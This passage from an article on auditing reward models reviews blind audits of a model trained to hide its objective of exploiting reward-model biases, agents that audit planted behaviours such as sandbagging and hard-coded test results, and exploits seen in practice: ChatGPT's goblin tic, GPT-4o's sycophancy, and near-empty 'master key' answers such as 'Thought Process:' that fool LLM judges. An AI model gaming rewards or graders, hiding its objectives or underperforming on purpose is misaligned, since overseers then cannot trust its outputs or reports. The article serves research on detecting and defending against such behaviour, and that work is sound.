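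Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. To succeed, a team had to work out that the model's strange habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself came from exploiting reward model biases. It also had to list more than 90% of the biases (at least 47).

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
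| 1 | Weights and training data | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | SAE features, plus forcing the first words of the model's answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Forcing the first words of answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. They could then get the rest of the 47 biases by searching the documents or asking the model, instead of discovering each one separately. Team 4 had no such shortcut and identified fewer than 15% of the biases, so at most seven. Real reward models don't come with a written list of their biases, so Team 4's result is a better guide to what people can find from behaviour alone, though it comes from only one team.

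Interpretability produced the fastest success, but a simpler tool could have done the same. The researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features activated. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward model biases, and the texts that activated it included the synthetic documents. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The search used a small outside model and no information from the model under investigation, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the SAE revealed hidden knowledge.

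SAEs did have an advantage when the search started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe that included chocolate for no reason. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, while the SAE feature for reward model biases was often active on them. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help in principle, but would want more blind tests before saying it helps in practice.

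Even this advantage may not carry over to reward models. The useful feature represented the idea that reward models have biases, which the policy had learned from text about them. A reward model can favour chocolate without representing that idea. It might only have a feature for chocolate with a positive weight on it, and an auditor would have to work out that the weight was a mistake.

### Automated auditors

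People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to language-model agents with chat, data search and interpretability tools. A single agent often fixated on its first hypothesis, and combining the findings of many agents roughly tripled the success rate. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour of any kind. It found most of the planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for people to review.

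*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 14 behaviours, including flattery, deference to mistaken users and invented citations. It plants each behaviour in four ways, which gives 56 models. An agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. The most effective tool uses a second language model to write varied passages for the target model to continue.

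In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own planted behaviour. They could also attach the adapter to other models built from the same base, including AuditBench's and a version of Marks and colleagues' policy that Anthropic rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B.

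| Auditor | What it had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, single agent | Hidden objective | 13% of runs |
| Bricken and colleagues, many agents combined | Hidden objective | 42% of runs |
| Bricken and colleagues, conversation agent | Ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench agent, chat only | One behaviour per model | 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench agent, best tool | One behaviour per model | 58.0% of runs |
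| AuditBench agent, introspection adapter | One behaviour per model | 59% of runs |
| Rebuilt policy, no adapter | 52 biases | 2 of 52 |
| Rebuilt policy, introspection adapter | 52 biases | 16 of 52 |

Some of these results look better than they are. Bricken and colleagues developed their investigator on the same task they used to test it, although they took steps to avoid overfitting. Shenoy and colleagues report that the next-best tool on AuditBench succeeded 53% of the time, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

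Only the last two rows measure recall of individual reward model biases, and the adapter's recall there is 31%. The adapter also never revealed the objective behind the biases, which was to please reward models.

AuditBench also shows that a tool can produce good evidence without leading the agent to the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Searches of reward models that return only features or strange texts can fail in the same way.

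AuditBench's success rate doesn't count false alarms, since an audit can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Shenoy and colleagues measured false alarms in a test on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. With the adapter, two models trained to sandbag reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models with other planted behaviours did so in 15.8%. Another way to check for false alarms is to include models with nothing planted. Anthropic did this in January 2026, when a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained for overt sabotage and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

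### Whether planted biases resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a behaviour can change the results more than the choice of tool. Some of AuditBench's models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had fairly mild training against confessing. Across all the tools, agents succeeded on these models 51.3% of the time. Other models learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, and success fell to 22.2%. On this harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Recall therefore depends on how the bias was planted as well as on the method being tested. Nobody knows which way of planting best matches the biases that reward models learn from preference data.

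Natural biases may be harder to find than planted ones. Marks and colleagues note that their documents stated the biases outright, while a real bias may come from slight patterns across thousands of examples and never be put into words. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of a network.

In another respect, policies are harder to audit than reward models. Most of the policies in these tests had been trained not to admit their behaviour, so an auditor couldn't rely on their answers to direct questions. A reward model outputs scores rather than answers, and it will score any text, so an auditor who suspects a preference for chocolate can test for it directly in minutes.

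Training may also fail to plant the intended behaviour, in which case not finding it doesn't count against the method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour.

The same study also tested its method against natural behaviours that other researchers had already found. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make a Qwen model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the trainable weights, on the theory that a model quickly learns what it already tends to do. The false claims reached 64% of the level that full training produced,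 and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This is encouraging evidence on a natural behaviour, but the method can only check for behaviours that someone already suspects. Testing against past discoveries also leaves out the behaviours that are hardest to find.

Even perfect recall on a small set of planted biases would be weak evidence that a method finds most biases. If the planted biases were a random sample of all the biases in a reward model, a method that found three out of three could still miss up to 63% of the rest, at 95% confidence. That limit would fall to 19% for 14 out of 14 and to about 6% for 52 out of 52. But planted biases are never a random sample, because researchers can only plant what they have thought of. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model against a list of known exploits, the next policy mostly used different ones.

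Comparing two independent searches of the same reward model would give a rough estimate of how many biases they miss, without planting any. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in a second. If one search finds 10 biases, another finds 12, and 4 are on both lists, the first search found a third of the biases in the second. That suggests its 10 biases are about a third of the total, which would be around 30, and the two searches together have found 18. The real total would probably be higher, because searches that rely on similar language models tend to find and miss the same biases.

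## Exploits first noticed in training runs and released products

People found some exploits without searching for them, because a policy learned them in ordinary training and someone noticed the result. In these cases we know that a policy did learn the exploit, whereas most searches don't establish whether one would. They are less useful for finding new exploits, since each was noticed only after a policy had learned it.

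### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the best-documented case, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it through several models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

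A very small fault in a reward could produce a rise like that of "goblin", which became 2.75 times as common. Under the formula for the optimal policy, multiplying the odds of a rare word by 2.75 requires a reward bonus of β · ln 2.75, or about a tenth of a point when β is 0.1. OpenAI hasn't published its β, and its training is more complicated than the formula, but nobody would spot a preference that small by reading a few scored answers.

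The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making mentions about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The Nerdy instructions themselves asked for playful language, so this didn't prove that a reward was at fault.

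OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. Codex compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher, compared with about half expected for a reward unaffected by the words.

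This is weaker evidence than counterfactual pairs would give, because an answer with a goblin metaphor is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. Replacing the goblin with a plain word and rescoring the answer would show how much the word itself affected the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the average difference in score.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the policy writes it more often. Some of the policy's outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".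 OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which bans talking about goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

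Only the first step of this investigation proceeded without a prior hypothesis. The users who complained described a general tone and had no hypothesis about rewards. One researcher then happened to notice the word "goblin", and the count, the breakdown by personality and the comparison of rewards all started from that word. The comparison still had one advantage of a search without hypotheses, since nobody had to guess which reward was responsible.

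A developer could run the same investigation without a starting word. It would count every word in the answers of two successive models, list those that had become much more common, and compare rewards for each. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000. A million answers from the old model would contain it about 100 times, give or take 10, so a rise to 275 could hardly be chance. Some of these words would reflect news events or changes in what users ask, and the reward comparison would help exclude those. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour but doesn't describe them, so they may already do something like this.

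### Flattery in GPT-4o

The goblins took months to trace, but a more serious fault in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, became obvious within days. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

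OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

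The weights matter because a combination of rewards can have a bias even if its main component opposes it. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.5 points on the main signal and gains 1.0 on user ratings (the numbers are invented):

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Net effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.45 + 0.10 = −0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.30 + 0.40 = +0.10 |

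Training discourages flattery in the first two rows and encourages it in the third, although neither signal has changed. An auditor who checked only the main signal would find nothing wrong, and one who checked only the ratings would find the bias but couldn't tell whether it mattered. Published search methods mostly examine one reward model at a time, so they would need to score answers with the full weighted sum to catch this problem.

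OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the user ratings, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

Several checks before release failed to stop the update. Automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

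The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence, including thumbs-up ratings. People who like flattery in training data will also like it in a trial. The expert testers provided a more independent check. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

The GPT-4o episode revealed little new, because researchers had documented sycophancy years earlier and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk in that model. A standard test for sycophancy would probably have detected it. The episode is more useful as evidence of the consequences, because the bias passed OpenAI's full review and reached the public.

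### Near-empty answers that earn full marks

Rewards for questions with a definite answer can also go wrong when a language model grades the answers. The grader, which researchers usually call a judge, reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, then replies YES or NO. The policy receives a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The researchers were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version as grader. During the collapse, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. Its entire answer was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another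 3%. The grader marked about 90% of these answers correct.

After seeing two such phrases in the run, Zhao and colleagues compiled ten near-empty answers, which they call master keys. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were opening phrases such as "Solution", including translations into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each answer to a range of graders on five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. A false positive is a near-empty answer that the grader accepts.

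| Grader | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for any key and question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM, trained for grading | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B, the repaired grader | 0.1 | 2.9 |

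Acceptance rates varied widely around these averages, both between keys and between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of competition-style mathematics questions but almost never on general-knowledge ones. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the hardest mathematics questions and "Solution" on 0.1%.

An exploit discovered in one run can also be used to find others automatically, with little effort. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for those closest in meaning to three of their English keys. They tried six of the results on GPT-4o, which wrongly accepted each of them at least some of the time. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to 50% of school mathematics questions. The search needed no guess about the grader's weakness beyond what the collapsed run had already revealed.

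Within the Qwen2.5 family, graders with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined a low false-positive rate with good judgement, and the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that a large grader solves the question itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's answer. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter grader's average rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't account for all the false positives. Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was an unreliable way to lower the rate, and raised the 7-billion-parameter grader's rate on school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%.

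To fix the problem, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually states a plan without solving anything. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the combined data. None of the ten keys was in the added data. The resulting grader, Master-RM, agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did.

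However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM started from the same base model and used only the original 160,000 examples, which cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the targeted sentences lowered it to 0.1%. They helped most in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Some later graders still accept these keys. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that Qwen3 models accepted at least one of the ten on most questions in every set they tried. When they trained small policies against one of these graders, half the runs on one set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. No run collapsed in this way after they fine-tuned the grader on examples of such attacks.

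The newest graders do much better on this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of near-empty or manipulative answer. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one, a lone opening brace. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and nothing else. All 14 were published attacks, so the results don't show whether these graders have other weaknesses.

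The collapsed run gives unusually complete evidence for an exploit. The phrase is the whole answer, so nothing else can explain the score, and it is obviously worthless even without a strong judge. The policy also reached it in ordinary training. The exploit was new, or nearly so. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reported at about the same time that punctuation and gibberish can fool models that grade mathematics. But this exploit was easy to notice because the run ended with one phrase in 94% of answers, and an empty opener in 2% of answers might have escaped attention.

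### Wedding parties and false jailbreaks

Researchers often share such stories without publishing them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. They chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such failures are. Two of the accounts involve a flawed reward model.

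The older case comes from a team at OpenAI that included Paul Christiano. The team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. People then tried prompts from a collection of fiction, and the GPT model steered every story to a wedding party. The transitions were usually sensible, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

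Christiano's explanation is that a weak sentiment predictor assigns weddings a higher probability of being positive than other happy events. Suppose it gives a wedding 99% and a reunion 95%. Readers may enjoy both equally, but the policy gets a higher reward by choosing the wedding every time. The fault lies in the repetition, as with "galactic" in the stories written by Baldo and colleagues' policy, so judging answers one at a time would miss it.

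In the other case, a search exploited its own evaluator. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built Rainbow Teaming to find varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses. The system keeps an archive of promising prompts, alters them and retains the best. At first it ranked prompts by a reward model's estimate of the probability that the language model's response was unsafe.

Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts that worked on the target, but also prompts that fooled the reward model. These altered prompts were so unlike the reward model's training data that it classified safe responses as unsafe. The search favoured them because they scored well, and the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work.

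Even a fairly accurate evaluator can cause this problem when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate prompts work, and the evaluator catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. It reports 199 successes, 99 of them false. A search that generates new prompts from these will copy the false ones too, and any change that produces more false positives will look like progress.

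The team replaced the score with a judge that compares responses, and Samvelyan says this judge was more resistant. Comparing may help because an error that affects both responses equally cancels out. Samvelyan gives no error rates for either version, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The same risk applies to every automated search for reward model exploits that uses a model as its judge. Bukharin and colleagues saw a version of it when they tested Adv-RM against competing methods, where one model judge labeled far more attacks successful than people did. Searching harder makes the problem worse, so people need to check samples from the end of a search, where scores are highest, as well as from the beginning.

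### Why one exploit can hide others

An exploit that nobody notices leaves no record, so these cases can't show how many others the same runs contained. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that one exploit tends to hide the others. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several graders. On its own, the model wrote any of the 14 kinds of bad answer only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and three runs with no added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They therefore mixed the bad answers into the model's earlier fine-tuning data, where each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

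Which exploit the policy learned first depended on how often it wrote each answer multiplied by how often the grader accepted that answer. With 256 responses per training step, an answer that the policy writes 4% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one written 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy learned an exploit, the first one had the highest product, though it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

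Once one exploit fills most of the policy's answers, others have little chance to appear, so a typical run reveals only one or two. Blocking the dominant exploit can expose another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the dominant answer in two runs and repeated the training, the policy learned a different exploit each time, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Prompt difficulty also mattered. Policies learned exploits on hard problems, which the starting model had solved about 17% of the time, but never on easy ones, which it had solved 76% of the time. When most answers in a GRPO group fail, a fake answer that the grader accepts scores well above the group average, and in these runs it counted for about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. A developer who tests a new grader only on easy problems could therefore see no exploit until full training.

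Testing the grader's accuracy beforehand doesn't establish whether it can be exploited either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based graders are more accurate than fixed rules but also easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two of the graders from that work on hard problems. The one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

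Their method predicts which known flaw a policy will exploit first, so it needs a list of flaws. For questions with checkable answers, a developer could work without a list by sampling the starting policy, collecting the wrong answers that the grader accepts, and looking for patterns among them. In the main runs, exploits that were initially rewarded fewer than 1.92 times per step (0.75% of responses) never took hold. A sample of 4,000 answers taken before training should contain at least about 30 examples of any exploit above that rate. The check would not have caught the goblins, because an answer that mentions one can still be correct.
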